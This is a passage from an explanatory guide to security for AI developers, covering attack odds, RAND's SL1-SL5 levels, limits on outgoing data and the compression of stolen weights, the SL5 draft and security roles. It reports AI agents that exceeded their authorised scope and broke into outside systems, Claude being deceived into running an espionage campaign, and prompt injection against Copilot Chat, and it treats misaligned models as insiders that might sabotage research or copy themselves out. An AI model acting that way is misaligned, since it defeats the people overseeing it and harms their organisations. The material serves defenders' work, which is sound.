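If each of 20 operations has a 5% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. The attackers therefore have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 10%, the defender would have to cut the chance of success per operation to about 0.5%.

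RAND would give a 5% chance of success a score of 1, which it describes as likely infeasible. That description is reasonable for a single operation, but an organisation that expects many operations may still need to defend against a route with a score of 1.

The calculation's main weakness is that it assumes the operations are independent. Twenty operations against one developer all face the same locks, software and staff. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer has a hidden flaw that gives each operation an even chance of success, and that without the flaw every operation fails. The average chance of success per operation is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds is now only about 10%, because nine times out of ten there is no flaw to exploit.

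Learning can instead raise the probability of success. If the attackers start at 5% and learn enough from each failure to add one percentage point to their chance on the next attempt, they have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The defenders also learn if they notice the failures. The 64% figure is best used as a warning against treating a 5% chance per attempt as negligible.

### When the asset is an idea

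Monitoring for large file transfers does little to protect an idea. Participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that some of the most valuable ideas in AI were compact enough to leak through an overheard call or a chat at a party. One example is the attention mechanism that today's language models depend on.

Ideas are hard to protect for reasons besides their size. Many engineers may need an idea for their work, and it may exist in several forms at once. Locking down the code for a training method, for example, does not secure the design document or the people who wrote it. Outsiders may also be able to infer the idea from how a product behaves. Valuable ideas are not noticeably easier to protect than trivial ones.

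Stolen weights work at once, but a stolen training method is useful only to a group with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, or to someone who can sell it to such a group. It may improve every model that group trains afterwards. But the method can lose its value if competitors discover it themselves or find a better one, so the threat model should include an expiry date for each idea it lists.

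Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the earlier study. By their count, 38 come from that study, some with substantial changes, and six are new. The new ones are surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of people in conversation, knowledge that former employees take with them, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The earlier study also listed 38 vectors, but the match is a coincidence, since the later list omits distillation and gives seduction its own entry.

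Twenty experts contributed to the study, half of them in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They were most worried about human intelligence, and judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes. The study cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking around and succeeded in 91% of attempts.

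The study matches the five levels of operational capacity with five insight security levels, which add to the protection of weights. They rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it. At the second level, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. The third introduces formal compartments, and the fourth uses encryption to separate them. At the fifth, people work on the most valuable ideas only at approved secure sites, and nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments.

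The experts largely agreed about the lower two levels. At the higher levels, some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding against leaked signals were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. Only one participant is listed as an expert in AI research, the work that the restrictions would slow down most. The study is therefore better evidence about the routes of attack than about how much closing them would slow research.

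### AI as the attacker's tool

The OC scale measures attackers largely by their people, time and money. AI weakens the link between these resources and what an attacker can do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers, a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and regards as sponsored by the Chinese state, convinced the company's Claude model that they were a security firm testing defences, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

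These figures come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. They measure only the share of the work, and the remaining 10 or 20% may have needed the most skill. Anthropic also describes GTG-1002 as a state group, so the case shows a capable attacker saving labour and is weaker evidence that an amateur can now do what a state does. An officer who accepts Anthropic's later claim that lone operators can do this should raise the OC1 and OC2 scores for the digital routes. The scores for bribery and planted candidates should change more slowly, since those routes still depend on people.

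The 2024 scores for discovering zero-days are already out of date. RAND marked seven vectors that could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark zero-day discovery, which it rated as beyond amateurs and difficult for a lone professional. Two years later, Anthropic's Mythos model found many zero-days. How much this helps weak attackers depends on who can get access to models like it and how quickly software makers fix the flaws.

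Cheap labour also allows more attempts, which could leave a defender worse off even if no single attack became more sophisticated. If AI lets an attacker run 60 operations for the price of 20, and each still has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from about 64% to about 95%.

### AI as a kind of insider

Developers now give AI agents (models that can take actions as well as answer questions) access to internal code, documents and computers, which lets the agents do much of what an employee can. Thiergart and colleagues count a model as a distinct form of insider threat if it is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or under an attacker's influence, because it might sabotage research or copy itself out of the developer's systems.

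An AI assistant can leak secrets without any bad intention. If it can read a company's whole codebase, it may suggest a secret method to an engineer who isn't allowed to see it. An outsider can also plant instructions in material that the assistant will read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite researchers who showed in 2025 that such instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, reveal code and passwords from private projects.

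In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents exceeded their authorised scope. In some cases, agents undergoing security tests broke into the systems of outside organisations. A threat model based only on the usual motives of human insiders (greed, grievance and fear) would not have covered these incidents.

An officer can treat each type of agent much like a new employee and write down what it may read, change and send outside the company. Unlike employees, thousands of copies of an agent may share one flaw and act on it at the same time, and the threat of prison does not deter them. But the company can record everything an agent does and test the same agent repeatedly, which it could hardly do with an employee.

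There is some expert support for making this a priority. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 contributors from industry, government and civil society ranked threat models of AI systems attacking their own host computers fifth for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and another co-founded a company that sells agent monitoring. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias, but the ranking is still an opinion about priorities and does not measure the danger.

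### One page for an invented developer

Larkfield AI is a fictional company with 300 employees, whose testers are worried about how good its newest model is at biology. The core of its threat model might look like this.

| Asset and copies | Must not happen | Stop attackers up to | Main routes | Team's judgement for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the newest model: training cluster, two customer-serving sites, one backup, one testing contractor's server | An outsider obtains a full copy | OC4 | Contractor's server; bribed administrator; agent with permission to move files | Contractor 60–80%; administrator 20–40%; agent unknown |
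| Training method: code, 40 laptops, chat, recorded meetings, researchers' memories | A rival obtains the complete method within 18 months | OC3 | Departing staff; conference conversations; coding assistant that can read everything | Single ideas will leak; complete method 20–40% |
| Training data: suppliers' originals, cleaned set | Someone alters it unnoticed | OC4 | Data supplier; stolen staff account | Unknown, because nobody has tested it |

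The rest of the page records what the company has left out and when it will look again:

- **Left out:** OC5 operations; seizure of the sites by armed force; pressure from the company's own government; interruptions to the public service.
- **Revise when:** a new model shows a more dangerous ability; anyone makes a copy in a new place; an agent gets wider permissions; Larkfield or a similar company suffers a break-in or a near miss; a trusted source reports that weaker attackers have gained a new technique. Otherwise, revise every six months.
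- **Responsible:** the head of security, with the chief executive's signature under the exclusions.

The page shows that the contractor's copy is the easiest way to get the weights, so Larkfield should have the contractor test the model on Larkfield's own machines and then delete the copy. This costs little and may do more good than an expensive product for the training cluster. The two entries marked "unknown" are also useful because they show the team what to test next.

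The exclusions need the most careful thought. By leaving out OC5, Larkfield accepts that a top-priority operation by a leading state would probably succeed, and its chief executive must be willing to defend that choice to people outside the company. Published threat models have similar gaps. Thiergart and colleagues name misaligned models as a threat but say the current draft contains no measures aimed specifically at them. RAND's 2024 list covers only weight theft, not the poisoning of training data. If Larkfield had copied that list, its table would lack the third row.

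### Common errors

People make extra copies for good reasons, such as fixing a fault or protecting against a fire, and then forget them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that poorly secured extra copies contributed to breaches at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Uber and Heathrow Airport. Defending the main copy against OC4 attackers achieves little if an amateur could break into a server that holds another copy. As well as asking staff about copies, the security team should regularly search the organisation's storage and compare what it finds with the list.

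Another error is to list tools instead of goals. "We use encryption and two-step login" leaves out whom these measures are supposed to stop. Encryption protects a stored file from a thief who takes the disk, but not from an administrator who holds the key. A better entry would be "no single administrator can remove a full copy of the weights", because a tester can try to disprove it.

Threat models also go out of date while people still rely on them. The expert ratings that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026 came largely from work around the May 2025 workshop, several months before Anthropic detected GTG-1002. A careful study can hardly avoid such a delay, but a company can if it names one person who must reopen the document when a trigger occurs and requires that person's approval for new copies and new agent permissions. Otherwise, an engineer setting up a new backup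 site has no reason to think of the threat model.

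## Choosing a level of protection and meeting it

Larkfield AI, the invented developer, has decided to stop OC4 attackers from copying its newest model and must now work out how much protection that would take. RAND's 2024 study of model weights is a starting point. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to the attackers with the same number on the OC scale. For each level, the researchers and their experts drew up a benchmark, the minimum set of measures they thought a system would need.

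| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Main additions | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Logged access, two-step login, software updates within two weeks | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights on servers only, physical security keys, testing by outsiders | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few storage sites, no direct reading of the weights, two approvals for sensitive code | Two |
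| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Physically separate storage, limits built into hardware, confidential computing | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated network, purpose-built devices, supervised access for everyone | Eight |

RAND is less confident about SL5, the highest level, than about the other four. It says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the attackers that level is meant to stop, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. The benchmarks are not a complete standard, and a company cannot be certified against them.

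An officer can use the levels to estimate what a given degree of safety would cost, but needs the threat model to decide how much safety the asset needs. Larkfield might keep its older models at SL2 and move only the newest one to SL4. If it publishes a model's weights, guarding its own copies becomes pointless. A four-person institute would do well to use ordinary commercial products to reach the lower levels. RAND warns that organisations at this stage that build their own security tools are more likely to add weaknesses than remove them.

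RAND generally advises organisations to get one level working properly before paying for the next. But it advises those that must climb several levels within a few years to start early on the higher-level measures that take longest to put in place.

### What each step adds

The first two levels require ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. At SL2, the weights stay on servers, not laptops, staff log in with physical security keys, and an outside firm tries to break in. The whole relevant development team may still have access to the weights, and researchers may copy them if the copies meet the same rules. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

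SL3 is meant to stop insiders too, so there must be far fewer ways to reach the weights. The organisation keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and even authorised researchers can no longer read them directly. RAND suggests three ways to keep working with them. Researchers can use a small set of functions that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer. They can run any code on a machine that releases very little data. Or they can work freely in a room that has no outside connections and that no storage device may enter or leave.

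The checked functions need care because even one that returns a single weight would give a user the whole model if called often enough. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings, allow full access to the weights and so fail all three tests.

At SL4, the defender stops trusting software at the most important points. An attacker who takes control of a server can remove a software limit on how much data leaves it, but can't increase the capacity of a slow cable by sending commands. RAND therefore calls for keeping the weights on physically separate machines and routing every connection through simple hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. Changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder with several stolen accounts can't propose and approve a change overnight. RAND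 suspected in 2024 that no standard cloud service could meet these requirements, which would be awkward for a company of Larkfield's size.

SL5 also requires the weights to stay either on a completely isolated network or inside tamperproof devices that can run and adjust a model but cannot release it. RAND knew of no such device for AI. Nobody may work with the system alone, and if staff lose a key, they cannot recover the data it protects. Staff must follow the rules even when the system is down and plugging in an outside device would fix it.

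### Why the layers must be independent

RAND uses "independent" to mean that each layer should hold even if the attacker has completely defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and a failure in any layer counts as a failure of the whole system.

The arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting past each of four layers. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting past all four is

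0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016,

or 0.16%. Now suppose that one administrator can switch off all four, and that the attacker has a 5% chance of recruiting or tricking that person. The overall chance of success rises to about 5.2%, more than thirty times as high. Adding four more layers under the same administrator would hardly help, because the attacker would still have the 5% chance. Larkfield would gain far more by dividing the administrator's powers.

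Layers with different administrators can still share a weakness. They may run on the same operating system or accept the same stolen password. A state with many zero-days can also defeat several separate products in one operation, so a defence that would stop an attacker with two zero-days may fail against an attacker with fifty. An earlier RAND study, cited in the 2024 one, found that a zero-day typically stays hidden from outsiders for five years after an attacker's developers discover it.

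That is why RAND goes from two layers to four and then eight. It gives no calculation for those numbers, so an officer should treat them as expert judgement. Four independent layers may protect better than eight that share a supplier.

### What the main controls cost researchers

The strictest controls protect the weights by making them harder to work with, so much of the burden falls on researchers. Thiergart and colleagues' 2026 draft standard for SL5 places each copy of a protected model in a "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines within a larger isolated network. Only systems that need the weights themselves, such as those that train or run the model, belong inside.

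Every program that runs in an enclave must first pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature showing its approval. The draft bans interactive coding there, so a researcher studying how a model works, who is used to changing a line of code and rerunning it a minute later, would need approval for each new version. The draft does let people try out less thoroughly reviewed code elsewhere on the isolated network, where AI models can also run experiments in confined environments.

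Confidential computing helps protect model weights while they are in use. A company can encrypt weights on a disk or in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to use them, and anyone who controls the machine may then be able to copy them. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area and lets others verify which code is running there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have written a paper on how the technique could protect both the customer's data and the model.

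RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was the next important step, although it was not ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. For example, memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the host computer's main processor, and the makers of commercial chips do not claim to stop physical attacks. Researchers also lose some flexibility because only approved code can run. The greater difficulty is that new security features take chipmakers years to build, so a developer has to ask for them long before it needs them.

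Shielded buildings help prevent attackers from intercepting the signals that equipment gives off or overhearing conversations near it. The "red zones" that Thiergart and colleagues model on government intelligence rooms have soundproofed walls, shielding against radio signals, and entrances with two interlocking doors. They generally have no windows, and nobody may bring in a wireless device, so staff can't do the protected work from home, take a video call at their desks or check their phones. A developer that wants to use the network from a second office has to build another red zone there.

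Checking suppliers limits which tools staff can use. At SL4, staff may run only software that has passed a thorough review, and RAND thought popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail because they rely on so many outside components. Rebuilding them in-house would take a lot of work. For hardware, Thiergart and colleagues call for tests and inspections, including X-rays of critical parts. They also require two encryption devices from different makers on each link between buildings, so that a flaw in one maker's product does not expose the traffic.

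A single company can inspect only part of a long supply chain. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends that the US Commerce Department map the suppliers of AI data centres and discourage them from buying components from China.

### Limiting outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data can protect the weights even after an attacker has broken in unnoticed. It works because the files are so large. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and only 10 gigabytes a day can leave the building, a thief who used the whole allowance would need

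2,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes per day = 200 days.

A thief might compress the files first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker willing to put effort into restoring the model afterwards could compress it by 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality. Compressing it by 16 times would cut the 200 days to 12.5. The table shows the effect on the 2-terabyte example and how low the limit would have to be to delay a thief for a year.

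| Compression | Time to remove the model at 10 GB a day | Limit that would make it take a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 days | 5.5 GB a day |
| 16 times | 12.5 days | 340 MB a day |
| 100 times | 2 days | 55 MB a day |

The delay gives the defender time to detect the theft. Brown and colleagues assume for simplicity that the chance of detection is the same each day. If that chance is 1%, a thief who needs 200 days has about a 13% chance of finishing undetected, compared with about 88% for one who needs 12.5 days.

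The evidence for such strong compression comes from small models. Brown and colleagues achieved the 16-fold result on a model with 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers), which lost 1.6% in accuracy on a standard test of knowledge. They suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters might shrink 160-fold, but they infer this from how closely the compressed parameters matched the originals. They also found signs that larger models compress more easily. A careful officer would therefore plan for at least 16-fold compression of a frontier model without treating the higher figures as established.

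RAND had partly anticipated the problem, advising defenders to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its files. Its example limit for SL4 is 5% of the model's size per year. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need about 15 months to steal it at 16-fold compression but only about ten weeks at 100-fold. For SL3, one example limits releases to less than 1% of the model's size per year, but another has 50 researchers who might each receive a gigabyte a month. Together they could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a 1-terabyte model.

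Brown and colleagues propose three further defences. A developer could train a model to make its weights harder to compress, or keep changing the weights while a thief is trying to copy them. It could also hide a forensic watermark in the weights to help investigators identify and trace a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues consider the watermark the most promising because it is cheap and fairly hard to remove. It might deter a company from openly using a stolen model, but it would not stop a foreign intelligence service from running one in secret.

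RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Whether the limits are practical depends partly on what the model is for. A limit of ten gigabytes a day would allow roughly three million pages of plain text, which is plenty for a research team. At ten pages per customer, it would serve only about 330,000 people, and far fewer if they wanted images or video. Such limits therefore suit a model that a company uses internally much better than one it sells to the public.

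### Two designs for SL5

The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 and draws on security engineers from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026, which covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, and leaves many other necessary controls to later versions. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, starting in 2028 or 2029. It does not expect them to work at that level now.

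In this design, the isolated network has no connection to the internet and offers no service to the public. Each weight enclave occupies a single site, and staff must carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept these restrictions partly because they expect companies to get value from their most advanced models by using them for internal AI research. If developers still depend on selling access to those models, the design will be much harder to adopt.

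The draft is frank about what remains unsolved:

- Companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help.
- Nobody can reliably detect training data or other inputs that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model.
- Long-distance links may be impossible to secure against a leading state, which could rule out training one model across several sites.
- The limits on outgoing data still lack numbers.
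- Suitable chips may not arrive in time.

The draft also lets a company's own head of security certify its buildings, and raises the question of whether such a certificate would mean much. Self-certification is a serious weakness for outsiders who would be harmed by a theft.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses the narrower task of running models that developers have already trained. The proposed design divides the system into strictly separated parts and joins them with data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. It keeps features to a minimum and uses mathematical proof to check that the most important components behave as intended.

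RAND says that organisations could build such centres today with proven technology, although in 2024 it wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". The two statements are compatible because a centre that only runs finished models can do without most of what researchers need. Its software stays fixed, it has few connections, and hardly anyone may enter. RAND accepts that these limits make such a centre unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND also calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so the claim that the centres would meet SL5 has not yet been tested in practice.

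### What developers promise, and where they stand

A company's published security promise may not cover the attackers a reader has in mind. For example, earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, the ASL-3 security standard aimed to prevent non-state attackers from stealing these models' weights.

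In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed this standard by changing a footnote. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence. Despite the matching numbers, ASL-3 is therefore not the same as RAND's SL3, which includes insiders among the attackers it is supposed to stop.

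The 2026 policy made a more basic change, to when Anthropic would pause development. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* archived in May 2025 made safeguards a condition for deploying or even storing a model that had passed a danger threshold. The company had also promised from the start to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. Under version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that the company's main justification was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down to add protections and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead.

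Anthropic says the earlier policy did lead it to build stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers. It also says some safeguards are difficult for one company to achieve alone. That is plausible for SL5, which RAND thought would probably require help from national security agencies. But outsiders can rely less on a promise that depends on what competitors do.

Other developers' promises need the same scrutiny. RAND noted in 2024 that policies of this kind, including OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, tied safeguards to a model's capabilities without concrete plans for security measures. The SL5 draft lists OpenAI's security chiefs, a former security chief of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's deputy security chief among its contributors. It states that a listing does not imply endorsement, so none of these companies has committed to SL5 by taking part.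 A reader comparing their policies should check which attackers each one excludes, whether it covers sabotage as well as theft, and what happens if the company misses its own standard.

Outside assessments put developers well short of the top level. The Financial Times report described earlier placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures in the lower levels. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, states that current best practice does not reach SL5 and that, without a change of course, developers will probably automate AI research before reaching SL5. The institute hosts the task force and so has an interest in showing that its work is needed, but its view is consistent with RAND's.

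None of these assessments is an audit. Auditors would also need a suitable standard, and two recent publications suggest that existing standards need work. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats the data centres that train frontier models as a distinct kind of infrastructure, because they hold so much value in one place and both states and insiders may want it. In July, the US standards agency, NIST, released a first draft of its own study of threats and security gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), for public comment.

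### The dispute over SL5

Experts, including those on RAND's panel, disagree about whether anyone can reach SL5. Tests by hired attackers can't resolve the disagreement, because they can't reproduce a billion-dollar operation with secret tools. The 2026 designs make SL5 more plausible for a finished model with few users. But the open questions in the draft standard are too large to call SL5 attainable yet for a company whose researchers need to change and study its models every day.

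Even if SL5 is attainable, it may not be worth the loss of speed. RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of both drawbacks and benefits varied widely. The choice depends on how much security reduces the risk of theft and how much it slows work. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival, and there is a 50% chance that the rival will steal its weights in the coming year and catch up. The expected loss is three months of lead. If strong security cuts the chance to 10%, the expected loss falls by 2.4 months, to 0.6 months. The developer is then better off with strong security as long as it slows work by less than 20% over the year.

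If the chance of theft starts at only 20% and security cuts it to 4%, the break-even point falls to 8%. (All these numbers are invented.) The calculation also assumes that stolen weights would let the rival catch up completely, which overstates the benefit of security if the rival lacks the computers to use them. But it leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model. Someone mainly worried about biological weapons would accept a bigger slowdown than someone who cares only about the lead.

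RAND's experts disagreed more sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless developers cut this number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. If each person with access independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of helping an attacker, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 2% with 20 people, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. A state might still prefer to target a small group, because it would know exactly whom to approach.

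RAND's benchmark for SL3 sets a separate limit for each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 may work with them directly in an isolated room, and 20 may make copies. This seems better than setting one total, since a researcher who can only ask a model questions is much less dangerous than one who can copy it. It will work only if the restricted tools are good enough that researchers don't constantly ask for exceptions.

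People also disagree about how strong security would affect competition between developers. Zabel and Muehlhauser argue that theft intensifies races, which implies that if a leader knows its model is safe from theft, it could spend longer on safety checks. But security doesn't slow a rival that is making progress on its own, and if only the careful developers pay for it, they may fall behind. Anthropic's case for its 2026 policy rests on that worry. A security requirement for every frontier developer would remove much of the disadvantage, at least within the countries that enforced it.

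Such a requirement could also entrench the leading developers. Armed guards, shielded buildings and custom hardware are expensive no matter how few customers a company has, so large developers can afford them more easily than small ones. Academics and independent testers might lose access to the most important models, leaving the public more dependent on what the developers say about them. A government could limit these effects by applying the strictest rules only to models that exceed a danger threshold, and by paying for secure facilities that smaller groups and outside testers could share.

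The task force's plan to prepare for SL5 without switching it on is meant to postpone the choice. A developer would pay early for the buildings and chips, which it can't obtain quickly, and put off the restrictions that slow research. The plan's weakness is that switching may take six months. A developer that waits until it has a dangerous model before deciding would have to guard that model with its old defences during the switch, just when a state would most want to steal it. To avoid this, it would have to start switching during training, before anyone could be sure that the model would need SL5.

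## Dividing the work among security roles

In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish recalled that he and Ben Mann, both part-time, were Anthropic's whole security team in 2022. Ladish left that year, but he understood that by early 2024 the team had grown to a few dozen people and was due to double soon. Its head was Jason Clinton, who had joined in April 2023 as the company's first chief information security officer, according to Databricks' speaker biography, *Jason Clinton*.

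A security team of two has to do a little of everything. Members of a team of a few dozen can specialise, which makes each of them better at one job but creates a risk that some tasks will be nobody's job. The US government's NICE framework, a shared vocabulary for cybersecurity work, is useful because it distinguishes work roles from job titles. One employee of a small organisation may fill five roles, while a large developer may hire thirty people for one role.

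Job adverts from OpenAI and Anthropic are the best public evidence of how AI developers divide security work. But an advert describes the job a company hopes to fill, and the daily work may well be more routine.

### The head of security and the engineers

The chief information security officer decides which attackers to plan for, which risks to accept and how to split the budget. At Anthropic, Clinton's remit covered detection and response, compliance, physical security, security engineering and IT. Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* reports that he later became deputy to Vitaly Gudanets, who had held the same job at Netflix. A chief information security officer depends on the chief executive for money and authority, and on the security staff to report problems honestly. The officer spends much of the week on hiring, budgets, requests for exceptions to rules,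 and talks with research leads about what they plan to build next. A common sign of failure is that the company has carried a serious risk for a year and no one remembers who accepted it.

Infrastructure security engineers build protections into the servers, networks and code that handle the weights. They might write the interface that lets a researcher query a model without being able to copy it. They also review designs, write and test code, and remove permissions that nobody needs. They depend on the researchers who have to use what they build, and their failures often show up as workarounds, such as a researcher copying the weights to an unapproved machine because the approved route was too slow.

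AI has increased the pace of this job and made it harder to do by hand. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude produces about 80% of the code Anthropic merges, and that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If human reviewers kept to their old pace, they would either delay most of that code or approve it without reading it.

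Corporate security staff look after laptops, phones, accounts and office software. *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026), an August job advert from Anthropic, includes automating changes to people's access when they join, move or leave, and building "exception and expiry workflows". An exception is permission to break a rule, and without expiry dates, exceptions can accumulate until the rule largely stops applying. If a company grants 40 exceptions a month and each lasts three months, about 120 are open at any time. If they never expire, 960 are open after two years.

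### The analysts and investigators

A detection and response analyst writes the rules that raise an alarm when something looks wrong, decides which alarms are real, and begins to contain the damage. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* role, open in September 2026, involves developing, measuring and tuning such rules and automating investigations. The analyst needs complete logs from engineers and standing permission to cut off an account at any hour. In a typical week, the analyst works through alarms, rewrites a rule that keeps triggering false ones, and takes a turn on call. The most obvious failure is learning of a break-in from someone outside the company, and a less obvious one is tired staff closing alarms without reading them.

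Threat intelligence analysts study attackers. They write short assessments of who is interested in the company and how those people work, so that others can change the defences. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*, also from September 2026, describes a job that covers both people who attack OpenAI and people who use its models to attack others. A bank's analyst would have no equivalent of the second group. The investigator searches the company's own records, public sources and data bought from vendors, then gives the findings to teams that can block accounts or improve detection. The analyst has failed if those teams change nothing in response, even if the reports were accurate.

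An insider-risk investigator works out whether a colleague's odd behaviour is theft, a mistake or a sign that somebody is pressuring them. Managers then decide what to do, with advice from HR and lawyers. Anthropic advertised the job in February as *Insider Risk Investigator* (2026), with "Technical & Human Intelligence" in the title, and was advertising for an investigator again in August, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. Most cases are probably routine, such as a large download by someone about to resign. In a serious case, the company may discover a theft only after the thief has started work at a rival. An investigator may also treat an innocent person as a spy, after which colleagues stop reporting anything.

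### Buildings, suppliers and tests

Physical security staff decide who can get near the machines and the people. Anthropic's *Lead, Data Center Security Operations (North America)*, from May 2026, puts one person in charge of a region's policies, guard contractors and incident response, and of getting security into the design of new sites before construction starts. Anthropic owns some of these sites and rents space at others in buildings run by another company, so the lead depends on the landlord to secure some of the doors. The lead's week includes site visits, contract meetings and arguments over floor plans. A failure may be a propped-open door, or a cable route through a shared room that nobody noticed until the building was finished.

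Counter-surveillance specialists search offices, homes and hotel rooms for hidden microphones, cameras and transmitters. In October 2025 OpenAI was looking for a senior manager to build a counter-surveillance programme, within a group that also protects prominent employees' homes and foreign travel. These specialists' skill is hard to judge because a search that finds nothing may have missed a device, but an employer can test them by hiding one. OpenAI's *Protective Intelligence & Threat Analyst* describes a separate job, watching for threats of violence. At Anthropic, one team handles intelligence, executive protection, investigations and travel security, according to Anthropic's *Protective Intelligence Analyst*.

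The supplier and compliance officer decides which outside companies may have access to the organisation's secrets, and gathers evidence that the organisation follows both its own rules and those set by others. Most of the officer's week goes to questionnaires, contract clauses and chasing colleagues for documents. The officer relies on the purchasing department to call before it signs a contract. A typical failure is a supplier that leaks secrets even though its file is complete. The officer should catch cases like Larkfield's testing contractor, which had a forgotten copy of the weights.

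OpenAI assigns parts of this work to separate roles. Its *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* runs secure facilities for work with government and manages the personnel checks that government requires. Its *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* investigates risks to unreleased products.

Red-team members attack their own organisation with its permission. They demonstrate a working attack route and list the repairs needed, then test whether those repairs hold. They depend on leaders to let them attack the most important systems. A red team that may test everything except the training cluster will report good results but reveal very little. The clearest sign of failure is an attack route that still works a year after the team reported it, although the engineers may be at fault.

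The name "red team" causes some confusion because AI developers also use it for people who test models. For example, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team used Claude to look for flaws in the Firefox browser and then tested whether it could exploit them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). That work shows what a model can do to other people's software, but provides little evidence of whether a spy could get into Anthropic.

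Few of these roles exist only because of state attackers. More often, a state changes what a familiar role involves.

| Role | In an ordinary company? | What state attackers add |
|---|---|---|
| Chief information security officer | Yes, if it is large | Authority over hiring, buildings and purchasing |
| Infrastructure security engineer | Yes | Limits that still hold after an attacker controls a server |
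| Detection and response analyst | Yes, often from an outside firm | A search for slow, quiet theft |
| Threat intelligence analyst | Mainly banks and other large targets | Long-term study of particular state groups |
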